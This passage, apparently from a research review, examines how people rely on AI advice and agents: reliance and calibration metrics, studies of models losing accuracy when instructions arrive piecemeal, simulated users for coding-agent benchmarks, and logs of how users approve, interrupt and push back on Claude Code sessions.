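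One problem with the usual definition of over-reliance is that it judges each decision by its outcome. If an AI is right 95% of the time and the user can't spot the other 5%, following it every time is sensible, even though some of those decisions will count as over-reliance. Fok and Weld's *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) distinguishes grading reliance by its outcome from grading the strategy behind it. Guo and colleagues turn grading the strategy into a calculation.

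They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's first answer and the AI's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. The calculation needs four scores. Here they are for the manager, with one point for each correct invoice:

- The baseline is the better of always following the AI and never following it. For her that is 75.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's score. Assume that the invoices contain enough information to settle every disagreement. The score is then 85, because on the other 15 invoices both answers are wrong.
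- The benchmark at her own rate is the best score available to someone who follows the AI in exactly as many disagreements as she did. She followed it in 30 out of 40, which happens to be the ideal number, so this score is also 85.
- Her actual score is 73.

Reliance loss is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. Discrimination loss is the loss from following it in the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark, here 10 points:

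reliance loss = (benchmark − benchmark at the user's rate) / gap = (85 − 85)/10 = 0

discrimination loss = (benchmark at the user's rate − actual score) / gap = (85 − 73)/10 = 1.2

By this definition the manager neither over-relies nor under-relies on the AI, although the formulas in the last table put her over-reliance between 15% and 84%. She needs help seeing which of the AI's verdicts are wrong, and telling her to trust it less would be bad advice.

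Guo and colleagues found much the same pattern when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with AI advice. Most of the loss in performance came from people following the AI on the wrong questions. They also followed it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they caused over-reliance.

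The second reanalyzed experiment was on fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' opinions, so the experiment can hardly show whether people and AI do better together. In the third experiment, people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Those who made their own prediction before seeing the AI's had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss, which is further evidence that asking for a first answer changes what is being measured.

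The benchmark is hard to estimate because, when every case is different, researchers can't know how often a given kind of case turns out one way or the other. Guo and colleagues' main analysis effectively lets the ideal decision-maker know each outcome, which exaggerates what a real person could achieve. They report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases and used a more cautious estimate. The method also allows only two options, the user's first answer and the AI's.

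### Scoring confidence

Researchers can also ask people how likely an output is to be right, and evaluate their answers with the same scores they use for a model's probabilities.

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far stated confidence is from the actual rate of success. The researcher sorts the judgements into bins by confidence, for example from 80% to 90%, and finds the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of outputs that were right. The ECE is the average gap, weighted by the number of judgements in each bin:

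ECE = Σ (judgements in bin / all judgements) · |average confidence − share right|

Zero is perfect. The ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and its value depends somewhat on the choice of bins.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, needs no bins. It is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the output was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better, and both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise the score.

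AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right output received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores give 0.5 on average, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Suppose three people each estimate how likely it is that each of an AI's 100 outputs is right, and 80 of the outputs are right. Ann says 80% for every output. Ben says 95% for 80 of them, of which 76 are right, and 20% for the other 20, of which 4 are right. Carol divides the outputs as Ben does but says 100% for the first group and 60% for the second.

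| | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 0.160 | 0.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 0.070 | 0.875 |
| Carol | 0.12 | 0.104 | 0.875 |

Ann is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a good output from a bad one. If she has time to check 20 outputs, she can only pick them at random and will find about 4 of the 20 errors. Carol is overconfident about every output, but if she checks the 20 she trusts least, she will find 16 errors. Carol's ratings are far more useful for deciding what to check, yet a study that reported only ECE would rank her below Ann.

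Models have the same weakness. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) collects AUROC values from earlier papers in which models answered factual questions, and most were between 0.70 and 0.85. The paper then simulates a well-calibrated model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. That share is about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and becomes negligible only at about 0.95. A user who discards an agent's less confident results would face the same trade-off.

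*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) used AUROC to compare how well people's and models' confidence distinguished right from wrong answers on the same set of model answers. Participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Their estimates scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' internal confidence, which participants could not see, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all long out of date. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

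In some cases, the wording of the explanation happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when that confidence was low. Users' calibration and discrimination were both better in these cases, but their own answers to the questions were no more accurate, so better confidence scores don't guarantee better decisions. Users probably recognised doubtful answers without knowing enough to replace them.

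Each participant rated only 40 answers, too few for a reliable individual expected calibration error (ECE), so Steyvers and colleagues calculated it for whole groups. In a group, one person's overconfidence can cancel out another's underconfidence.

### Trust questionnaires

In most trust questionnaires, people say how much they agree with general statements. Unlike a stated probability, which can turn out to be too high or too low, these answers have no correct score to be compared with. Jian, Bisantz and Drury published the best-known questionnaire in 2000. People rate 12 statements about an automated system from 1 to 7, some expressing trust and others suspicion. McGrath and colleagues produced a three-statement version in 2025 so that researchers could repeat it during a task with little disruption. Other researchers write their own short lists. Schemmer and colleagues used four statements,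 including "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind."

Trust and reliance are loosely linked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment that used a scale to measure people's trust in an AI and willingness to rely on it. Scores on the scale had a correlation of 0.43 with how often people followed the AI's advice, accounting for about 18% of the variation. People who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to give the AI lower scores.

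Trust scores and reliance are only loosely linked, partly because a questionnaire measures trust in the system as a whole, while people decide whether to rely on it case by case. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, highlighting influential words raised relative AI reliance from 30% to 39%, but average trust was about 4.4 out of 7 with or without the highlighting, so a questionnaire alone would have missed the effect.

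People also follow advice they doubt, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites several studies in which they did so with an AI. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may also report high trust in a system merely because it agrees with them.

Even an accurate trust score would not show whether more trust is a good thing. In Schemmer and colleagues' study, participants who trusted the AI more were slightly more likely to accept its good advice and slightly less likely to reject its bad advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments included some kind of subjective rating, and they argue that such ratings can't show whether reliance was appropriate.

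### Why agents are harder to study

The catering manager never gave a first answer about her suppliers. She delegated the analysis hoping to save four hours, and ranking the suppliers herself beforehand would have taken most of that time. Without a first answer, an experimenter can't calculate the switch fraction, the weight of advice, either part of Schemmer and colleagues' measure, or Guo and colleagues' two losses. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review collected a first answer.

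Schemmer and colleagues suggest estimating the missing answer from data on how people do the task without help. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, do something similar for whole pieces of work. They record a person's screen, keystrokes and clicks, divide the work into steps, and estimate how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. The offloading score is the share of steps saved:

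(steps without AI − steps with AI) / steps without AI

If the supplier analysis would take 50 steps by hand and the manager needed 20 with the agent, her score is 0.6.

The researchers tested the score on 40 experienced freelance developers, who built small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and the other half had four. Earlier studies had found that people rely more on tools when they are short of time, so a sound measure of reliance should be higher in the one-hour group. The average offloading score was 0.45 with one hour and 0.31 with four, which was statistically significant. Ratings of mental workload hardly differed. The share of AI-written code that people kept was 15% with one hour and 5% with four, which was not statistically significant. But with only 20 people in each group, this is weak evidence that the simpler measure, the share of code kept, fails.

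The offloading score measures how much work people handed over but not whether they were right to do so. Padmakumar and colleagues therefore asked the developers ten questions about how their own code worked. Developers with higher offloading scores generally understood their code less well, but one cluster who had used the AI to learn about unfamiliar tasks had fairly high scores and still understood their code well. So whether a given level of reliance is appropriate depends on what the user wants from the work.

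A session also contains many choices, but the usual measures treat reliance as one decision to accept or reject. The manager's page contained correct sums, a defensible definition of "late" and a bad decision about blank dates. Counting the page as one acceptance would hide these differences. Ibrahim and colleagues propose measuring acceptance component by component, comparing the user's draft with the final version, and tracking how much of the AI's output people adopt from turn to turn. None of these methods covers choices the user never noticed. The manager neither accepted nor rejected the removal of 140 orders, because she didn't know about it. Errors also carry forward, so an experimenter who counted the blank dates, the ranking and the recommendation as three cases of over-reliance would be counting one mistake three times.

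Another suggestion is to plant known errors in an AI's output and count how many of them people catch. This estimates d directly and doesn't require a first answer. The accuracy of the estimate depends on which errors are planted, since a misspelt supplier name is much easier to spot than a missing group of orders.

Long jobs also produce few results to score. Twenty sessions are too few to measure a user's calibration, just as 20 pilot tasks are too few to estimate an agent's success rate precisely. Measuring one person's calibration on hour-long jobs would take weeks of work, and the model might change in that time.

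Many jobs have no single right answer. For these, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest judging reliance by whether the user achieved their goal. Over-reliance then means relying on the AI and not achieving it. But luck again affects the measure, since a supplier who looked sound on any reasonable analysis may still go bankrupt next month. For personal and moral advice, people may not agree on what a good outcome would be. An experimenter can then randomly assign the agent's preferences and measure how far users' choices move towards them.

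## Simulated conversations in which instructions arrive in pieces

The catering manager explained the blank dates only after her agent had finished the page. People often add an important detail late. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, ran the best-known simulation of this situation. They gave language models the same tasks either all at once or a piece at a time, and the models did much worse with pieces. The paper first appeared in 2025, and newer models have replaced all the ones it tested. (Laban also led the study of long chains of document edits.)

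### Splitting a task into shards

Laban and colleagues start with a complete instruction from an existing benchmark and split it into shards, short messages that each carry one piece of information. One of their examples is a school maths problem about a boy called Jay, who is preparing for a snowball fight with his sister. He can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. To split the problem by hand, put the question first and give each fact its own message:

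1. How long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight?
2. He's fighting his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He needs 60.
5. Two melt every 15 minutes.

Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. A model that answers after the fourth message will probably give 3 hours and have to change that answer when the fifth arrives.

The shards together must contain everything in the original instruction. The first must state the goal, and the others must make sense in any order. A language model proposes the split, and the researchers discard it if models given all the shards at once score less than 80% of their score on the original. Two of the researchers then review each split by hand.

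The main experiment has three conditions:

- Full: the model gets the original instruction in one message.
- Concatenated: the model gets all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list. This shows whether the rewording did any damage.
- Sharded: the model gets at most one shard per turn.

In the sharded condition, another language model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It is given all the shards and the conversation so far. At each turn it picks the shard that fits best, such as one that answers a question the tested model has just asked, and rephrases it lightly. Software scores every attempt at an answer, and the conversation ends when an attempt is right or the shards run out. The best attempt counts, so models get several chances in the sharded condition and only one in the others. The researchers checked several hundred conversations by hand and found that simulation errors had disadvantaged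 the tested model in fewer than 2% of them.

### The size of the drop

The experiment covered 15 models and six tasks: writing Python functions, writing database queries, calling software tools, solving maths problems, captioning tables and summarising documents. Each task had 90 to 120 instructions, and each model tried every instruction ten times in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations.

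Scores were on average 39% lower, in relative terms, in the sharded condition than in the full one. Every model did worse on every task. GPT-4.1, for example, fell from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries and from 96.6 to 72.6 on Python. Scores in the concatenated condition were 95% of those in the full condition, so the rewording explains little of the loss. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, lost about as much as the rest.

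### Aptitude and unreliability

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do some tasks, or that it now does them only some of the time. Laban and colleagues separate these possibilities using the ten scores for each instruction:

aptitude = 90th percentile score

unreliability = 90th percentile score − 10th percentile score

They then average both measures over all the instructions. Suppose a model tries ten instructions ten times each, and its average falls from 90 to 60. Here are two extreme ways that could happen, adapted from the paper:

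| | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full: nine instructions always solved, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Sharded, with lost aptitude: six always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Sharded, with lost reliability: nine solved in 6 or 7 runs out of 10, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |

The real results were closer to the last row. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. In the sharded condition, a model's scores on good and bad runs of the same instruction typically differed by about 50 points.

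These measures probably exaggerate the contrast. Four of the six tasks are scored pass or fail. If a model solves an instruction from one of those tasks in only three runs out of ten, its aptitude on that instruction is still 100, because the 90th percentile score is a pass. A fall from ten successes to three therefore counts entirely as lost reliability. Still, one failed conversation is weak evidence that a model can't do the task.

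Splitting an instruction into just two shards made GPT-4o much less reliable. In a side experiment with 31 instructions, its unreliability was 19 points when it got the whole instruction at once, 49 with two shards and 71 with eight. Laban and colleagues conclude that the number of shards matters little once there is more than one, but the rise from 49 to 71 suggests that it mattered a fair amount for GPT-4o.

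### Why models get lost

Laban and colleagues describe how models write long replies, attempt a full answer before they have the facts, fill the gaps with wrong assumptions, and then rely on their own mistaken attempts.

On the maths and Python tasks, conversations scored 30.9 on average when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. Part of that difference may come from the design. A conversation ends with the first right answer, so a successful first attempt will tend to fall at the end.

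Shorter replies were associated with higher scores on five of the six tasks. On database queries, the average score was 43.8 with the shortest replies and 31.3 with the longest. The researchers suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with what the user said. Even correct answers seemed to retain material from earlier attempts, since correct Python programs were 27% longer when instructions arrived in pieces than when they arrived all at once. Models also neglected the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations pointed to documents from that turn and 8% to documents from the second.

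These findings are all correlations. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the last habit directly. They took finished sharded conversations, kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. If models fail because they rely on their earlier mistakes, this change should improve the final answer.

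The edit raised scores by only 2.7 points out of 100 on average, about a seventh of the loss from sharding. The effect varied greatly by task. Scores rose by 22 points on tool calls but fell by 13 on Python, where the earlier drafts presumably contained useful work. On tasks scored pass or fail, 51% of failed conversations passed after the edit, and 15% of successful ones failed. Some of the new passes may be due to luck on a second try, although the edit clearly beat a plain second try on 40 selected conversations with one small model.

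### Recaps and restarts

Laban and colleagues tried two ways of reminding a model what the user had said. A recap restates every shard in one last message. A "snowball" repeats all the earlier shards each time the user adds a new one. These are average scores on four of the tasks:

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| Concatenated | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Sharded, with a recap at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |
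| Sharded, with a snowball | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| Sharded | 50.4 | 59.1 |

The recap recovered about half of the loss, but under favourable conditions. It came just after the last detail, which a real user might not recognise as the last, and it included a statement that the model's earlier answers were wrong. The snowball is more realistic but recovered less.

The recap and the concatenated message contain the same list of facts. GPT-4o scored 76.6 when the list came at the end of a failing conversation and 90.9 when it came at the start of a new one, which is the paper's best evidence for restarting. Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to consolidate all their requests into one instruction, and to paste the result into a new conversation. They didn't test this with instructions consolidated by a model, which might leave something out, so 90.9 is probably the best case.

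Two simpler remedies did little. Telling GPT-4o in advance that the user might not give all the information at once, and that it could ask for clarification, raised its average from 59.1 to 60.2. With the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, set to zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was about 3 points in the full condition but still about 30 in the sharded one.

### Lost ability or misread intent

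Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models keep their ability in these conversations but misread what the user wants. They break down the probability of a response R, given the conversation C, by summing over every intention I that the user might have:

P(R | C) = Σ P(R | I) · P(I | C)

P(R | I) reflects how well the model carries out an intention once it is clear. P(I | C) is the probability that the model infers that intention from the conversation. Liu and colleagues argue that only the inference gets worse. Given a vague request, a model guesses what an average user would want, which is sensible because its training rewards helpfulness and often penalises evasive replies. If the user then sends another fragment, the model may treat it as approval of the guess. Liu and colleagues conclude that larger models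 and better training can't solve the problem on their own.

One proposed remedy is a mediator, a separate model that rewrites the conversation as one complete request for the answering model. It follows a short list of rules that another model derives from five past examples per task. On four of Laban and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5.2 averaged over 90% when it received the full instructions at once, 48.5% when they arrived in pieces, and 72.6% when the mediator rewrote those pieces. A memory tool that stores facts from the conversation and retrieves them later raised GPT-4o-mini's average only from 53.6% to 56.5%, so forgetting is probably not the main problem.

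The two explanations are more similar than they sound. Laban and colleagues also found that models mostly keep their aptitude, and the mediator in effect restarts the conversation automatically with a consolidated instruction. Its success weakens one part of Liu and colleagues' argument, the claim that the conversation lacks the information needed to identify the user's intention. That is true in the early turns, but by the last turn the simulated user has revealed every shard, and the mediator can often reconstruct the request from them.

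### Newer models and changing requests

The drop seems to have shrunk since 2025, though by how much depends on the test. According to The Decoder's news report *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*, Laban's team repeated the experiment on newer models and found a drop of 33%, down from 39%. Some models lost only 10 to 20% on Python. Li and colleagues reran the six tasks and scored only the final answer. GPT-4o lost 19.3 points out of 100, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7. GPT-5.2 lost more than 40 points in Liu and colleagues' test. That loss is much larger partly because they left out captions and summaries, where scores start low and have less room to fall.

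*Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation* (2026) reports a similar drop beyond the original tasks, on questions that take several steps to answer, including when the model can search documents. With search, some of the drop comes from the search itself, because splitting a question changes which documents it finds.

The simulated user in a sharded conversation never has a change of mind. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built conversations in which the user does. They make a benchmark task the last turn and work backwards to invent earlier turns that could have led to it. In these turns the user may reveal a detail, revise one (a restaurant in New York becomes one in Brooklyn), or switch to a related task (from finding a restaurant to booking it). Each type of change happens twice. These are the percentages of tasks that GPT 5.5 got right:

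| | Maths | Database queries | Search | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole task at once | 99.0 | 80.0 | 65.0 | 86.0 |
| Details revealed in pieces | 96.0 | 76.0 | 46.0 | 80.0 |
| Details revised | 97.0 | 77.0 | 61.0 | 90.0 |
| Task switched | 87.5 | 65.0 | 62.0 | 82.0 |
| All three | 80.5 | 71.0 | 57.0 | 80.0 |

Revealing details in pieces, the change closest to sharding, lowered GPT 5.5's scores by only 3 to 6 points, except on search, where the drop was 19. Switching tasks did the most damage on maths and database queries. The coding scores come from 50 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little. Three other models, including GPT 5.1, scored zero on coding when the user made all three types of change. Tack and colleagues attribute such collapses to agents using up their 100 tool calls per turn, so the zeros partly reflect that limit.

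The study also offers evidence on the dispute about intent. Tack and colleagues asked GPT 5.1, at the end of each turn of the maths conversations, what the user currently wanted. It answered correctly 98% of the time when the user had revealed two details, but only 82% of the time when the user had switched tasks twice. Restating the current request at every turn raised GPT 5.5's score on database queries with task switches from 65% to 75%, compared with 80% when it received the whole task at once. Models therefore seem to misread intent mainly when the task changes, and some of the loss remains even when the intent is spelled out. Users have good reason to start a new session when they switch tasks.

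### Simulated users for coding agents

Sharding mostly tests short answers in a chat. In an agent session, the user can also look at the work so far and object to it. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *SWE-INTERACT* with 75 programming tasks from three benchmarks. They modelled the user on the "expert nitpicker", the most common type of user in SWE-chat, the collection of real coding sessions. This user opens with a brief, vague request, inspects the agent's files, and adds requirements one at a time.

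Claude Opus 4.8 solved 50.7% of the tasks when it got complete instructions and 26.7% when it worked with the simulated user. GPT 5.5 fell from 48.0% to 24.7%, and its average cost per task rose from $2.78 to $9.84. Sonnet 4.6 started lower and fell less, from 21.3% to 18.8%.

The study has no concatenated condition, so it can't separate the effect of gradual disclosure from the effect of the simulated user's rewording, which may be large. The researchers also tried a plainer simulated user that handed over the requirements when asked. With it, Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 each solved 29.3% of the tasks, only a few points more than with the nitpicker and far less than with complete instructions. In an AI review of 287 failed runs, programming mistakes and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the faults. Another 12% were requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, which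 is a fault in the test.

The model playing the user may also affect the results. Opus 4.8 solved 22.7% of the tasks when Opus 4.7 played the user and 30.7% when GPT 5.5 did. GPT 5.5 inspected the agent's work far more often than Opus 4.7 and gave more detailed criticism.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Together*, stayed closer to real use. They began with 11,260 recorded coding sessions and turned 109 of them into tasks that any agent can attempt. For each task, the simulated user has an account of what the original person wanted and when they tended to step in. After each of the agent's turns it either sends a message or stays silent. An AI judge scores the final code against a checklist that is the same for every agent. The researchers also measure how much steering each agent needed:

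user correction = number of corrections + 0.2 × number of nudges

In a correction, the user says that something is wrong, while in a nudge the user only hints at it. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on both measures, passing 63% of its runs with an average user correction of 1.38. MiniMax-2.7 did worst on both, at 40% and 2.17. Across the seven models tested, the correlation between user correction and pass rate was −0.92.

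This correlation is across models, so it doesn't mean a user would get better results by correcting an agent less. Weaker models make more mistakes, which lower their scores and prompt more corrections. The correlation also depends heavily on the models at the extremes. Four of the seven had nearly the same user correction, between 1.53 and 1.59, although their pass rates ranged from 52% to 58%.

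Researchers are starting to vary the simulated user as well as the agent. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) converts existing coding benchmarks into conversations with several user types drawn from SWE-chat, including a "vague requester" who leaves most decisions to the agent.

### Training models to ask

A model that asked for the missing facts before answering would avoid some of these failures. Giving GPT-4o permission to ask made little difference, so some researchers train models to ask. If training rewards each reply on its own, an immediate answer will usually look more helpful than a question. CollabLLM, a training method from 2025, instead rewards a reply for its effect on the rest of the conversation, which it estimates with a simulated user. It can therefore reward a clarifying question that leads to a better answer.

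Li and colleagues list reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, among the methods that have reduced the loss from piecemeal instructions. This is evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim that training alone can't solve the problem, but it doesn't show that training can eliminate the loss. Liu and colleagues also object that users usually expect a provisional answer immediately, so a model that keeps asking questions may annoy them.

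A model trained this way may learn habits that suit simulated users better than real ones. Wu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Suh and colleagues, which found that simulators based on real human behaviour produced substantially better assistants than simulators that were only told to play a role.

### How simulated users differ from people

The simulated user in a sharded conversation never gives up in frustration and eventually supplies every detail, which people often fail to do. Laban and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which annotators who had to convey a complete instruction through a chat did so only 34% of the time. Laban and colleagues therefore believe their simulation underestimates how often models get lost in real conversations. Raghavendra and colleagues also cite warnings in other research that simulated users can be too cooperative, which inflates agents' success rates.

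But simulated users can also be less helpful than people. The user in a sharded conversation rarely objects to a wrong answer and mostly supplies the next fact. A person who read that Jay would be ready in 3 hours might well reply that the model had left out the melting. Liu and colleagues criticise the simulation for this. The loss in real conversations could therefore be larger or smaller than 39%, even for the models that Laban and colleagues tested.

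Simulated users also know from the start what they want, because in both sharding and SWE-Interact the complete request exists before the conversation begins. Neither captures what happened with the catering manager, who had never thought about the blank dates until she saw a recommendation that looked wrong to her.

SWE-Together's simulated user is hard to tell from the real one. Four people compared pairs of sessions, one with the real user and one with the simulated user, and picked the simulated one as real 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But the simulated user can't edit files and can speak only between turns, so it can't be used to measure how much work a user would save by interrupting the agent mid-turn. For example, if the manager had been watching the trace when the agent dropped 140 orders, she could have stopped it there.

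## Records of real sessions and how people steer agents

In logs of real sessions, Claude Code users stop the agent mid-turn in roughly 5% to 9% of turns, depending on how experienced they are. Most such evidence on agents comes from four 2026 studies, all mainly about coding.

### Where the logs come from

Two of the studies come from Anthropic, which keeps records of how people use its products. Its autonomy study, from February, measured how long Claude Code works alone and how people supervise it. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), from June, examines who makes the decisions in a session and whose sessions succeed.

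The other two studies use public records. Baumann and colleagues built SWE-chat from the projects of developers who had installed a logging tool made by the company Entire. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the moments when developers objected to something an agent had done.

| Study | Sample | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, autonomy | 500,000 Claude Code sessions for some results, and 998,481 tool calls by customers' own agents | Late 2025 to early 2026 |
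| Baumann and colleagues, September version | Almost 18,000 sessions from 589 users | January to September 2026 |
| Anthropic, expertise | About 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people | October 2025 to April 2026 |
| Tang and colleagues | 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects | September 2024 to April 2026 |

SWE-chat has more than tripled in size since April 2026, and some of its results have changed a good deal. The figures below come from the September version unless dated otherwise.

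About 69% of SWE-chat's sessions used Claude Code, and about 16% came from Entire's own project. The dataset also misses some of the worst sessions, because if a developer throws away everything the agent did, there is no commit (a saved change to the project) and the log never becomes public. Baumann and colleagues had a language model rate each session's success from 0 to 100, and the average was 73.2. They calculate that it would fall to 58.6 if missing abandoned sessions made up 20% of the total and each scored zero.

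Tang and colleagues took 5,785 of their sessions, more than a quarter of the total, from SWE-chat, so where the two studies agree, some of the evidence is the same events counted twice.

### From approving actions to watching

According to Anthropic's autonomy study, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions, which suggests that they were still paying attention.

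The two trends are consistent if experienced users supervise by watching the trace and stepping in, rather than by refusing individual actions. If the catering manager had been auto-approving actions, the agent would have deleted the old draft without asking, and she could have saved it only by noticing that the agent was about to delete it.

Anthropic interprets the rise in interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, which is plausible, but there are other possible explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and the default settings steer new users towards approvals, as Anthropic acknowledges. The interruption rate is also measured per turn, so it could be higher with auto-approve if those turns run longer and give users more chances to interrupt.

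The most experienced users are also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. The published curves don't separate people who changed their habits from cautious people who stopped using the product early.

Users sometimes interrupt an agent for reasons other than catching a mistake. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, the user already had enough help to carry on alone, and in 5%, the requirements had changed.

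Claude Code makes a specific tool call when it has finished a plan and is ready to start work. In the SWE-chat dataset, this call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls, but it was the last one before the stop in 14.7% of interrupted turns. Baumann and colleagues conclude that users often step in just as planning ends, before the agent has changed any code. Some logged interruptions are therefore closer to rejecting a plan.

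Most turns are short enough to watch without much effort. The median turn lasted around 45 seconds in Anthropic's data and about 20 seconds in SWE-chat. Long turns are harder to supervise, but they are so rare that an average interruption rate is almost no evidence of how people supervise them. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45.

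People seem to supervise agents less closely on complex work, based on data from agents that other companies have built on Anthropic's models. Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest goals and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

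It is also unclear how much protection approvals gave. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, a security newsletter article, reports that people approved 93% of permission requests. They could have stopped reading the requests, or they could have read every one and found nearly all of them harmless.

### Do agents ask more often than users interrupt?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. Both rates rose with task complexity, but Claude's rose faster, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues, who limited this analysis to Claude Code so that they could compare results, found that users interrupted more often than the agent asked. The agent asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it was writing, while users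 interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%.

SWE-chat's overall interruption rate of 4.5% is close to the 5% that Anthropic found among newer users. The difference between the two studies must therefore be mainly about questions, most likely because they count different things. SWE-chat appears to count calls to a Claude Code tool that pauses the work and offers the user a set of options. The full dataset contains 8,601 of these calls and about 229,000 prompts, or just under 4 calls per 100 prompts, which fits the reported rate. If so, a question that the agent typed at the end of its reply would not be counted.

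Anthropic seems to have looked more broadly. Claude read a sample of turns and grouped its reasons for stopping. The most common was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), followed by gathering diagnostic information or test results (21%). Claude stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request only 13% of the time, to request passwords or other access 12% of the time, and to get approval 11% of the time.

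The mix of work may matter too. In SWE-chat, agents asked questions in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or changed, and in 2.7% when the user wanted code explained or tested. Users who asked for more code to be written or changed would therefore see more questions. Applying both definitions to the same sessions would show how much of the conflict is real.

Neither count measures whether the agent asked the right questions. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask about things that don't matter.

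### How often people push back

In SWE-chat's Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after 45.7% of prompts, or 50.2% if interruptions are included. Agents may get things wrong much less often than these figures suggest. Tang and colleagues found about 0.05 breakdowns per user message in command-line sessions, even though roughly two-thirds of those sessions came from an early version of SWE-chat, in which the pushback rate was already 41%.

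Part of the gap is because one breakdown can provoke several complaints. The rest probably comes from how strict each study was. Tang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 extract possible breakdowns from each session, then ran a second pass to discard those the conversation didn't support. This removed nearly half, leaving 16,118 of 29,896. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining breakdowns and judged 93% to be genuine.

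Baumann and colleagues used a much broader definition. They told the model labelling the messages to count "on second thought, skip the tests" as a correction, though the agent had done nothing wrong. They also told it to lean towards pushback when an unclear message contains words such as "wrong" or "undo".

The labels are also rough. The small model that assigned them, chosen partly for its low cost, agreed with human experts on whether a message was pushback in 79 of 100 test cases. If all its mistakes went in one direction, the true rate could be as low as about 25% or as high as about 67%. The mistakes probably cancel out to some extent, but the "half of all prompts" figure still has a wide margin of error.

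Other researchers define pushback differently. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), a project that simulates users from recorded sessions, includes questions that doubt one of the agent's choices, while SWE-chat's instructions treat "why did you use a list here?" as an ordinary question. *SWE-WhatIf* also excludes messages that add information the agent could not have had, whereas SWE-chat includes messages that supply missing context. When the manager wrote back to explain what the blank dates meant, her message was pushback by SWE-chat's definition but arguably not by *SWE-WhatIf*'s.

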